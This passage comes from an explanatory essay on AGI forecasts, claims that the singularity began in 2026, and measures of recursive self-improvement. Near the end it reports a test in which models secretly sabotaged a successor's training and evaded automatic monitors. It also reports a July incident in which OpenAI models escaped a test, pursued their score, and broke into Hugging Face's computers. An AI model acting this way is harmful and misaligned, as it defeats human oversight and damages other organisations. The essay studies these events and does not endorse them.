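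Kokotajlo and Lifland disagree about how quickly AI will improve at that skill, which they call research taste, and Kokotajlo expects faster progress. When Lifland put his own figure into Kokotajlo's model, the predicted time from automated coder to superintelligence rose from 1 year to 1.75 years.

In a pilot survey, METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute asked 8 experts on AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters how likely it was that, within the next few years, AI would progress as much in two years as it did from 2018 to 2024. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the experts' median was 20 per cent and the superforecasters' was 8. Even when asked to suppose that AI already beat human researchers at month-long projects, the superforecasters went no higher than 18 per cent. With groups this small, one person's change of mind could shift the median. But the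 last answer still suggests a wide disagreement, because many people in AI companies would regard such a system as the start of an intelligence explosion.

Two kinds of evidence could help the two sides agree. One is a randomized trial in which researchers do whole projects with and without the best AI, to measure its effect rather than relying on impressions. The other is the pace of AI progress. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI tests into one score, has been rising by about 15 points a year. If AI were tripling the speed of research, that rate should rise steeply without a matching increase in spending on computers.

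### Do the tests measure useful work?

The AI Futures Project reported in April that events were moving about 65 per cent as fast as its *AI 2027* scenario had predicted. The blog Second Thoughts objected that this average came mainly from test scores and data-centre construction. In the same comparison, uplift, which is closer to real usefulness, was only 17 per cent of what the scenario had predicted. AI companies' revenue was at 80 per cent of the prediction and later passed it.

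By August the project's overall estimate was 70 to 90 per cent, and it explained the poor uplift score partly by having revised its own estimate of where uplift had started. That explanation is honest, but it also means that nobody can measure uplift well, even though it is the most relevant of the measures.

Revenue has some merit as a measure of AI progress because companies pay for tools they find useful rather than for high test scores. Anthropic's revenue had been growing tenfold a year. But revenue can grow because many people make light use of a tool, so it doesn't show that the tool could do anyone's job.

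*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) is the largest direct check. Experienced workers made over 60,000 judgements of AI's results on more than 6,000 text-based tasks from the US Department of Labor's list of what people do at work. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, models succeeded roughly 60 per cent of the time in the second quarter of 2024 and over 70 per cent by the third quarter of 2025. Mertens and colleagues project success rates of 88 to 97 per cent on most such tasks by 2030.

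The projection is not extreme. A rise from 60 to 70 per cent takes the odds of success from 1.5:1 to 2.3:1. If the odds keep growing at that rate, they will pass 10:1, a 91 per cent chance of success, at the start of 2030.

Both camps can cite this study. In the spring of 2024 the best models had a time horizon of around ten minutes on METR's software tasks, but in this study they did 90-minute tasks more often than not. METR's figures may therefore understate how useful AI is in ordinary offices. But the workers were asked whether a result was minimally usable, which is some way below the standard of a good professional, and the tasks came one at a time with instructions attached. A job also involves noticing what needs doing. Malcolm Murray, who helped write the *International AI Safety Report*, told The Guardian that AI would need many more practical skills for the messiness of real life,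 and that people were starting to see how much inertia there is in the world. HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026) relays his remarks.

This dispute will end when companies hand whole jobs over to AI. If ordinary companies let AI do a department's work for a year, with nobody checking each result, and their customers can't tell the difference, the tests were measuring the right thing. The tests were measuring the wrong thing if firms keep buying AI but nearly all their staff are still busy correcting it.

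### Are language models the right road?

Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, thinks human-level AI is possible but that language models won't lead to it. The French outlet Alliancy reported in September 2026 that he still called them "not a viable path". In 2024 he said human-level AI was at least a decade away, and probably much further.

One of LeCun's arguments compares the data that children and language models learn from. He estimates that a four-year-old has taken in about 10¹⁴ bytes through the eyes, roughly as much as a large language model gets from text that would take a person hundreds of thousands of years to read. The child has learned from this to understand that unsupported things fall, while the model has been trained only on descriptions of this. LeCun wants systems that learn to predict what will happen in the physical world, and he has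 founded a company to build them.

Another argument is that longer answers are more likely to go wrong. If each word a language model writes has a small chance e of making the answer wrong, an answer of n words has a (1 − e)ⁿ chance of being correct. With an error rate of one in a thousand, an answer of a thousand words is correct 37 per cent of the time, and one of ten thousand words almost never is.

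The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that the error rate e stays fixed and that mistakes can't be undone. Newer models often notice and correct their mistakes, and their lengthening time horizons mean that they have been failing less often per hour of work. The data argument has held up better, but it applies more to robots than to desk jobs, and the Forecasting Research Institute's definition covers only desk jobs. LeCun could therefore be right about robots and Kokotajlo about AI that does desk work.

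Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and emeritus professor at New York University, argues that language models imitate patterns and fail on cases unlike their training. He thinks they need explicit rules and symbols like those in older AI programs. He called *AI 2027* a work of fiction, according to HotNews.ro. His position has become harder to test because many of today's systems write and run ordinary computer programs. Marcus sees this as support for his view, while his opponents reply that the language model writes the programs.

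Many researchers share some of this doubt. In the October poll that Playtech reports, 52.4 per cent said AGI would need a fundamental breakthrough, and only 19.4 per cent thought present methods were enough. Yet 66 per cent said AGI already existed or would arrive within five years. Those two groups add up to more than 118 per cent, so at least 18 per cent of respondents must belong to both. They think AGI needs a breakthrough and expect one soon, which is reasonable when so many people are looking for it.

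Marcus has at least agreed to a test, through a bet he made in late 2024 with Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI. The bet covers ten tasks for AI to do by the end of 2027, such as following the plot of a new film and writing long programs without bugs. If AI manages eight of them, Marcus gives $2,000 to charity, and if it doesn't, Brundage gives $20,000. At those odds, Brundage would need at least a 91 per cent chance of winning to break even on average. Some of the tasks, such as writing books worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, are extremely hard, so Marcus could win even if most people would say human-level AI had arrived. For LeCun, the decisive case would be a language model with no new design that learned an unfamiliar physical job about as quickly as a teenager.

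### Should history or the present trend set the starting estimate?

Someone who knew nothing about AI except its history would not expect success soon. Researchers have pursued human-level AI since 1956, so they have had 70 years of failure. A rule that goes back to the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace turns such a record into a forecast. After m failures in a row and no success, the chance of at least one success in the next n attempts is

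n / (m + n + 1)

If each year counts as one attempt, the chance of human-level AI by 2030 is 4/75, or about 5 per cent, and it doesn't reach 50 per cent until 2097.

But we could count research effort instead of years. If the effort going into AI research doubles every five years, the next five years will contain as much effort as everything since 1956, and the same rule gives about an even chance by 2031. That is 66 years earlier than the estimate from counting years, though both use the same history. A starting estimate "from history" therefore depends on what one thinks drives progress, which is itself in dispute.

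The record of past forecasts is still a good reason for wide margins of error. Long-range forecasts have often come true less than half the time, and past forecasters of AI favoured dates about twenty years off whenever they were writing. Lifland's own model pointed to late 2029 in April, but he gave mid-2030 because he expected it to contain mistakes he hadn't found. In August, for much the same reason, his colleague Brendan Halstead put the chance of an automated coder by January 2030 at 60 per cent, below the model's 70 per cent.

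Relying on the present trend has its own drawback, because dates swing with the latest model. During 2025 Lifland's median for AGI moved from 2031 to 2035. In January 2026 newspapers reported that Kokotajlo's group now expected AI to code on its own in the early 2030s, with superintelligence in 2034. (Kokotajlo's own date was a little sooner, late 2029.) In April the dates moved about a year and a half earlier, and by November the group was back at 2027. One change in April shortened the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. Over nine doublings, that alone makes a date more than a year earlier.

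Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) made a more cautious forecast, which has held up no better. It judged an 80 per cent success rate on month-long tasks unlikely by the start of 2028. Progress from Mythos Preview at the four-month pace would reach that rate in about March 2028, close enough to the forecast date that few people would now call success by then unlikely.

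A series of short-term forecasts can show which starting point is right, though no single event can. People who start from history should shift towards the trend if they keep underestimating the next year's progress, as many have since 2021. If progress falls below the trend for two or three years running while spending holds up, those who start from the trend should rely on it less.

### Are the real questions technical at all?

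Fisher and Severini think that most of this misses the point. They divide the debate into "transformationalists", who expect AI to remake society, and "skeptics", and argue that the two sides part over three questions which science can't settle:

1. Can there be intelligence that isn't biological, and would we recognise it?
2. Over what span of time does it make sense to predict technology?
3. Will innovation go on accelerating, or will it hold steady or stagnate?

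Philosophers have long debated the first question, but disagreement about it explains almost none of the spread in the table. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts give AGI an 80 per cent chance of arriving this century, and only 3.9 per cent of researchers in the October poll called it impossible. John Searle argued that a computer running a program doesn't understand anything, but he could have accepted every date in the table, because these definitions concern what a machine does and not whether it understands.

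Some informed people disagree about whether long-range forecasts can be trusted. The economist Daron Acemoglu limited his estimate of AI's effects to ten years and distrusts anything longer. Margaret Boden, a philosopher of AI, objected to long-term prediction altogether. That is why neither of them appears in tables of predicted dates like this one. This disagreement matters less among people who do give dates, since many of their dates are less than ten years away.

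Their third question is the important one, and it is more open to evidence than they allow. They picture a race between innovations and bottlenecks, the obstacles that each new idea has to overcome. Progress stagnates if bottlenecks grow faster, while faster growth in innovations leads to a singularity. To support the sceptical side, they cite economists who found that research productivity has been halving about every 13 years. To keep progress steady, the world has to increase its research effort by about 5.5 per cent a year. That is hard with human researchers, who take decades to train, but it would be easy with AI researchers if AI can do the work and there are enough computers for the experiments. People are collecting data on both conditions.

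Kokotajlo and Lifland are the clearest counterexample. They would answer all three questions the same way, yet their forecasts still differed by two years in April, mostly because of two numbers in a spreadsheet. Fisher and Severini have described the dispute between people who forecast AGI and people who think doing so is foolish, but they haven't explained why the forecasters disagree with each other.

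They also demand too much proof from people who say AGI is on the horizon, asking them to show that technology will keep growing exponentially. A forecast of AGI for 2029 needs only a few more doublings, even if growth then stops for good. Their criticism does apply to Kurzweil, who needs exponential growth to continue until 2045, and to anyone who calls the outcome certain.

### Interests and company

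People who expect human-level AI soon and people who doubt it accuse each other of believing what suits them. AI companies need enormous investments, and a forecast of AGI in two years helps raise them. A person who has given up a normal career to work on AI risk would find it hard to decide that the danger is fifty years off. Among the doubters, academics who built their reputations on other methods have reason to hope that language models will disappoint. LeCun has a company that depends on language models falling short, and Marcus has for years been publicly associated with the view that they will.

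Financial interests can't fully explain the disagreement. Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and was prepared to lose his shares so that he could criticise the company freely, yet he still expected human-level AI soon. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* argues that Anthropic's prediction is unlikely to come true, although it was written by people who work closely with the AI companies.

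Who people talk to may matter more. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks, but those at universities were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at the leading companies. The company researchers see unreleased systems, which gives them evidence that outsiders lack, but they also spend their days among colleagues who expect the same future.

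The forecasts with the earliest dates are not independent of one another either. Kokotajlo set his doubling time for uplift partly by deferring to Lifland and to Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. The AI Futures Project gives some weight to company researchers who expect automation even sooner. Redwood's article on Anthropic thanks both Kokotajlo and Lifland for comments. In August the AI Futures Project was encouraged that three methods, based on time horizons, uplift and revenue, gave similar dates. But the same few people had chosen the inputs for all three, and conceded that they might have unknowingly favoured their existing views.

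AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 researchers who had published at six leading venues, and 10 per cent replied. Its staff think people at the leading companies are underrepresented because those companies now publish less. They collected the answers 21 months before the results came out, so the 2042 forecast reflects what a mainly academic group believed at the end of 2024.

Opinions within a group change slowly, too. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 264 of its panellists to rate, on a ten-point scale, how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040, then asked them again nine months later. Although AI had improved a great deal in that time, 74 per cent of them changed their rating by no more than one point.

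Fisher and Severini add that belief in early AGI can help bring it about. The rivalry Vinge described makes believers hurry, and their spending sustains the trends that forecasters extrapolate. Kurzweil did not have to account for his readers' influence on the computing trends he extrapolated.

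## Had the singularity begun by 2026, as several AI leaders said?

In 2026 Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Jack Clark each said that the singularity had begun, and Demis Hassabis said it was near. They didn't all mean the same thing, and Musk didn't explain what he meant. One version of the claim that can be checked is that AI systems improve their successors so effectively that progress keeps speeding up without extra people or computers. The best estimate from 2026, though rough, is that they don't yet do this.

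### Who said what

Altman (2025), the chief executive of OpenAI, was the first to declare that the singularity had begun, writing in *The Gentle Singularity* that "we are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started". The event horizon is Vinge's idea of a future that nobody can foresee, but Altman predicted AI systems with new insights in 2026 and useful robots in 2027. He was describing accelerating change, and TechRadar quotes him as writing that "the singularity happens bit by bit". According to Shivam, in *AI singularity explained*, he also mentioned a "larval version of recursive self-improvement" but added that this was not the same as a system rewriting its own code without human involvement.

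Sam Altman was less careful in an episode of the podcast *Relentless* released on 25 July 2026, where he said, "We're now, like, in the singularity." ABC News, in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026), took him to mean that AI can now improve itself, but the remarks it quotes don't define the term.

Musk, whose company SpaceX develops the Grok models, had posted "We are in the Singularity" three days earlier. Shivam treats this as support for Altman's remark, but Musk posted it before the podcast came out. Musk had also said much the same in January, according to IBTimes UK's *What Is the Singularity*.

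Hassabis of Google DeepMind made his remark about the "foothills of the singularity" in May, when he also called current progress on AI agents a dress rehearsal. Shivam counts the foothills remark as one of four declarations, along with the opinion of Nvidia's Jensen Huang that AGI had effectively arrived. But Hassabis was saying the singularity hadn't happened yet, and Huang was talking about human-level AI.

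| Speaker | Claim | Closest meaning | Could anyone check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, June 2025 | The takeoff has started and will be gradual | Accelerating change | Partly, by measuring whether progress speeds up |
| Hassabis, May 2026 | We are in the foothills | Unclear | Not without a definition or a date |
| Musk, July 2026 | We are in it | Unclear | No |
| Altman, July 2026 | We are in it | Intelligence explosion, if ABC News understood him correctly | Yes, on that reading |
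| Clark, October 2026 | AI is starting to speed up science beyond people's ability to keep up | Accelerating change, with some of the event horizon | Yes, but he gives no measurement |

### Clark's lecture to the IMF

Clark is a former journalist who co-founded Anthropic. On 17 October 2026 he told an audience of economists, bankers and policymakers at the International Monetary Fund's meeting in Bangkok that "The singularity is here". Clark (2026), in *Import AI 477*, published the text. His argument goes roughly as follows:

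1. The singularity is a period when AI speeds up science and technology so much that people struggle to keep up.
2. For half a century, most countries have needed more and more researchers to keep finding new ideas.
3. AI has already transformed one kind of skilled work. Anthropic's researchers produce almost ten times as much code as they did in the company's first four years.
4. In 2026 AI began to do frontier science too. It has contributed to major results in mathematics, designed viruses and operated laboratory equipment, and often the same model can do all of this.
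5. Frontier science takes creativity, so AI that can do it should also succeed in many other fields, including AI research.
6. Training a human scientist takes many years, but anyone with enough computers can copy an AI scientist at once. The world's ten million scientists could soon direct a billion virtual ones.
7. So science as a whole will speed up in the coming years.

Clark presents a forecast as news. His conclusion is in the future tense. He has good evidence of what AI systems can do, but he doesn't measure how fast science was moving in 2026.

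The test scores Clark cites are striking. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many academic fields, the best score rose from 8 per cent in January 2025 to 67.7 per cent. His best example is TheoPhysEval, a set of 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at first scored in the high eighties per cent, and its responses firmly stated that some of the official answers were wrong. The physicists checked and found several subtle mistakes in their own work, and Astra's final score was 49 out of 50.

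According to Suvrat Raju, one of the physicists, the checking began with the answers that the models seemed to have got wrong. Corrections made this way tend to raise the score, because nobody would have noticed a mistake that a model and an expert had both made. The result is still extraordinary, because Raju doesn't know anyone who could solve a significant fraction of the problems without AI. But people had chosen every problem, and choosing good problems is a large part of science.

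In November, Clark gave another example in *Import AI 482*. AI agents had to measure a material's thermal properties with the help of a simulator whose physics was sometimes wrong. At their default settings, only GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 reliably reported how uncertain their results were.

Step 5 is weaker. Shortly before the lecture, Clark wrote about Humanity's Sixth Sense, a test of the ability to infer what pictures and videos imply, such as whether a bookcase has room for more books. People scored 93.1 per cent, while the best AI system, again GPT-6 Astra, scored 53.6 per cent. Since the same model can find a physicist's mistake, success in science does not reliably predict success elsewhere.

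Clark concedes the main problem with step 6, which is that a billion virtual scientists would need laboratories, and there are already too few for human scientists. He also warned that many new drug candidates would be of little use if doctors could test only a handful.

His one figure for the size of the change came from Anthropic's modelling, in which American output reaches $44 trillion by 2030 if AI can do a broad range of work by itself and businesses adopt it quickly. TVN24's *Współzałożyciel Anthropic ostrzega. "Nie potrafimy jeszcze sobie wyobrazić"* puts current output at a little over $30 trillion, so the economy would have to grow by 9 to 10 per cent a year. Clark admitted that this sounds outlandish, and for a rich country it does. But nobody called it a singularity when China grew at about that rate for three decades, partly by catching up with richer countries.

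Clark's claim could be tested. In a later issue, he defined the singularity as the period when science and technology advance faster than people can make sense of them. His example was a conjecture about quantum computing that Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis made in 2008. The company Physical Superintelligence reported that its system, which ran an unreleased Anthropic model, had a complete proof by the third day. Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof, accepted it.

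Mathematicians then had to understand the proof. If someone recorded how long they take to understand each new machine proof, and whether the number of unexplained proofs is growing, we could see whether Clark is right about mathematics. These records would need a baseline, because it has been a very long time since any scientist could follow all of science.

### When does self-improvement sustain itself?

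People at the same company can disagree about whether recursive self-improvement has begun because they define it differently. Transformer's *The fuse is lit on the intelligence explosion* quotes Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, as saying in March 2026 that recursive self-improvement "in the broadest sense" was already happening. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses the term only for a system designing and developing its own successor with full autonomy, and says, "We are not there yet".

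Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, avoid this argument by asking how strong the feedback is. They start with algorithmic efficiency, or how little computing it takes to train a model to a given standard. Between 2019 and 2026, the computing needed to match GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, fell by a factor of 700, halving about every nine months.

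A better algorithm affects later progress in two ways. It can make the next improvement easier or harder to find, and usually makes it harder, because people find the easy improvements first. It also produces more capable AI, which can then help with the search. Cunningham and colleagues measure each link by its elasticity, the percentage change in one thing when another rises by 1 per cent. Progress keeps speeding up by itself if

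direct effect + (effect of algorithms on AI × effect of AI on discovery) > 1

Making algorithms 1 per cent better has to speed up further improvement by more than 1 per cent, with the same number of researchers and computers. The total plays the same role as φ in Sandberg's growth equation.

Suppose the direct effect is 0.3 and the other two effects are 0.4 and 0.5. The total is 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.5, so the loop fades. If the other two effects are 0.8 and 1.5 instead, the total is 0.3 + 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.5, and the loop grows. If the total is E, each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1−E) times as long as the previous one. The first doubling takes nine months, which is close to the recent average, but the other numbers are invented.

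| Doubling | Fading loop (total 0.5) | Steady growth (total 1) | Growing loop (total 1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 9 months | 9 months | 9 months |
| Second | 13 | 9 | 6.4 |
| Third | 18 | 9 | 4.5 |
| Fourth | 25 | 9 | 3.2 |
| Fifth | 36 | 9 | 2.3 |

AI keeps improving in the fading loop, but more and more slowly. In the growing loop, the intervals add up to about 31 months, after which the formula gives infinity. Real progress would slow before then if shortages of data, computing or experiments pulled the total back below one.

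AI companies also keep buying more computers, so AI could improve faster and faster for a while even if the loop were fading. Rapid progress therefore doesn't prove that the loop sustains itself.

Cunningham and colleagues used the Epoch Capabilities Index to estimate the strength of the real loop. They calculated that it would sustain itself only if each point on the index made AI research at least 15 per cent more productive, and estimated that the actual gain had been about 9 per cent a point since coding agents appeared. Over 15 points, about a year's rise, a gain of 9 per cent a point multiplies productivity by 3.6, and a gain of 15 per cent multiplies it by 8.1. On their figures, a year's progress could more than triple researchers' productivity without the loop sustaining itself.

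The 9 per cent may well be too high, because it comes from reports of how much AI speeds up engineers, and these vary widely. Anthropic's employees estimated a fourfold speed-up, which works out at almost 10 per cent a point when spread over 15 points. METR's highest figure for developers is 1.2 times, which is probably too low and works out at about 1 per cent a point.

But Cunningham and colleagues also think the gain per point has been increasing, so the loop could become self-sustaining soon. Two of them, writing for METR (2026), called the calibration "very loose" and said they couldn't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

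Other researchers disagree about what would happen next. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, argue that once AI automates AI research, the feedback could outweigh the growing difficulty of finding improvements. Their argument is compatible with weak feedback in 2026, when people still did much of the work. Nathan Lambert, in Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, expects friction to outweigh the feedback. He argues that the more agents a company puts on a problem, the more of their work is repetition, and he invokes the complexity brake, Paul Allen's old argument against Kurzweil.

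Even a self-sustaining loop might not transform much outside AI companies. Cunningham and colleagues point out that AI could become very good at improving training methods without getting much better at most other valuable work. Such progress could meet a narrow definition of an intelligence explosion and still leave most human affairs recognisable.

### How much AI research does AI do?

Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "led" 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. People supervised the work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate who had led it. The share rose steeply, but it doesn't measure how much faster research went. If the 26 per cent is a share of working time, and Claude did its part instantly while everything else took as long as before, research would take 74 per cent of the old time and go only 1.35 times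 as fast. Claude also helps with work that it doesn't lead, so the real gain could be larger. But in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, its safety report on the model, Anthropic found no sustained doubling of the pace of progress due to AI.

Claude does best when people have set up the problem. Shivam describes an Anthropic experiment in which Claude agents closed 97 per cent of a performance gap on an AI safety problem. Two human researchers had closed 23 per cent in about a week. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and Clark writes in *Import AI 467* that the agents did well only after a researcher had pointed some of them in promising directions.

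The same issue describes a harder test. Researchers from Princeton and elsewhere asked Claude Opus 4.8 to answer the central questions of two unpublished papers. The model handled the engineering, but it settled too early on a few lines of research and made poor use of feedback. The researchers who wrote the original papers graded the results as conference submissions and rejected both. Clark commented that "the singularity could be delayed".

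By October Clark had become more confident, partly because of a test called TasteVal, and he moved his date for full recursive self-improvement from 2028 to 2027. TasteVal measures how well a model designs experiments and learns from them when working on a fixed research problem. On eight tasks, Opus 5.5 scored 2.3 times the baseline set by 24 human experts, with a margin of error from 1.15 to 4.37, so its lead may be slight or very large. Opus 5.5 is newer than the model that wrote the rejected papers, and a model can do well on TasteVal without finding anything new to report.

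That was just before he told the IMF that the singularity had begun. He could believe both because his idea of the singularity is about the speed of science and doesn't require AI to build its own successor. His lecture did not announce Good's intelligence explosion.

Later evidence was impressive but didn't change the answer. Clark reported that one researcher at the start-up Mirendil had trained a decent language model from scratch in three and a half months, with less than $10 million of computing. He thinks that a year earlier the job would have taken a team of ten or more. Mirendil said it had not reached fully autonomous self-improvement. In FrontierML, a test in which agents spend money on training AI models, Opus 5.5 raised its score by 58.8 points with $200 a task, compared with 66.1 points for a human researcher. Even the AI Futures Project's November forecast put the intelligence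 explosion in 2027.

Human supervision of this kind of work is not very secure, either. Scale AI gave six leading models routine jobs in training a successor and told them to sabotage it secretly. According to Clark, they succeeded in 48 per cent of 374 attempts. When the testers limited false alarms to 2 per cent, automatic monitors caught between 56 and 81 per cent of the successful attempts. The models were following instructions, so this doesn't show that they would sabotage a successor on their own. But it does mean that people could hand over much more of AI research without being sure the work was sound.

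### The doubters

Shivam collects the replies that several researchers gave to Business Insider after Altman's podcast. Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, doubted that even Altman believed what he had said. Altman had recently remarked that AI could be doing a "significant fraction" of OpenAI's research by March 2028, which makes it hard to see how OpenAI's systems could have been driving their own improvement nearly two years earlier. Traders on the betting site Polymarket were also doubtful, giving OpenAI an 11 per cent chance of announcing AGI by the end of the year, according to IBTimes UK.

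Roman Yampolskiy, who studies AI safety, said, "Rapid progress is not itself the singularity." More frequent model releases can also make progress look faster than it is, because companies may be releasing it in smaller pieces. Anthropic once took 444 days to release its next leading model, and by 2026 it took about 60. At their usual pace, scores on the Epoch index rise 18 points in 444 days and only 2.5 in 60.

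Nick Bostrom compared the singularity to falling into a black hole, because people may not be able to tell when they cross the edge. If he is right, Altman may not be able to tell whether the singularity has begun. Bostrom saw only the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement, since current systems don't keep learning after their training.

The economist Ajay Agrawal objected that AI systems "do not want anything". This matters less, because a nuclear chain reaction doesn't want anything either.

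Only James Barrat, who has written for years about the dangers of AI, agreed with Altman. He said that AI had already "slipped from our control", citing the July incident in which OpenAI's models escaped from a test and broke into the computers of Hugging Face, another AI company, which counted about 17,600 actions by the attackers. But Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had worked with Armstrong on the study of famous AI predictions, told Fortune that the models kept pursuing the test score they had been given as a goal throughout. Escaping from a test, though alarming, is different from building a better model. Even Clark thought that people were still in control, according to TVN24, though he warned that they had only a few years to put proper safeguards in place.

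### Selling the singularity and asking to slow it down

All four of these AI leaders benefit commercially if people believe AI is about to transform the world. Ars Technica's *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* (2026) criticizes many of Altman's statements for sounding like "hustles" or "pitches". In *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public*, even the sympathetic newsletter Faster, Please! called him hardly disinterested. Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity* that Altman was trying to persuade people that everything would be fine when, by default, it won't be. Describing the singularity as both enormous and gentle suits a company that has to attract investors without frightening governments.

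Clark had a lot at stake when he spoke in Bangkok. TVN24 noted reports that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public in November, at a valuation of up to $2 trillion. Clark also advised governments to build more power stations, data centres and laboratories, all of which would help Anthropic sell its models.

But in the same lecture he asked for restraint and for "unusual and serious rules" for companies like his. KSAT's *IMF-World Bank meetings focus on global risks and potential benefits of AI* (2026) quotes him as saying his children's toys face more regulation than the superintelligence he works on, and adds that Anthropic had just proposed a coordinated way to pause development. Business Standard's *AI risks may outweigh benefits without safeguards, warns IMF chief* reports that he didn't think safety testing and disclosure should be completely voluntary.

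Many of his colleagues had made a related request in July, when about 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including Anthropic's chief executive, signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI research, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

Companies don't usually ask governments to restrict what they sell, so these requests are some evidence that Clark and his colleagues mean what they say. That evidence is inconclusive, because a pause for everyone would keep today's leaders in front, and warning that a product is dangerously powerful also advertises its power. Clark and his colleagues could also be sincere but mistaken.

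An AI company that thinks the singularity has begun could better support the claim by publishing its data. Cunningham and colleagues would most like to see how fast the company's algorithms are improving, how it divides its research spending between people and computing, and what share of its technical advances came from AI.
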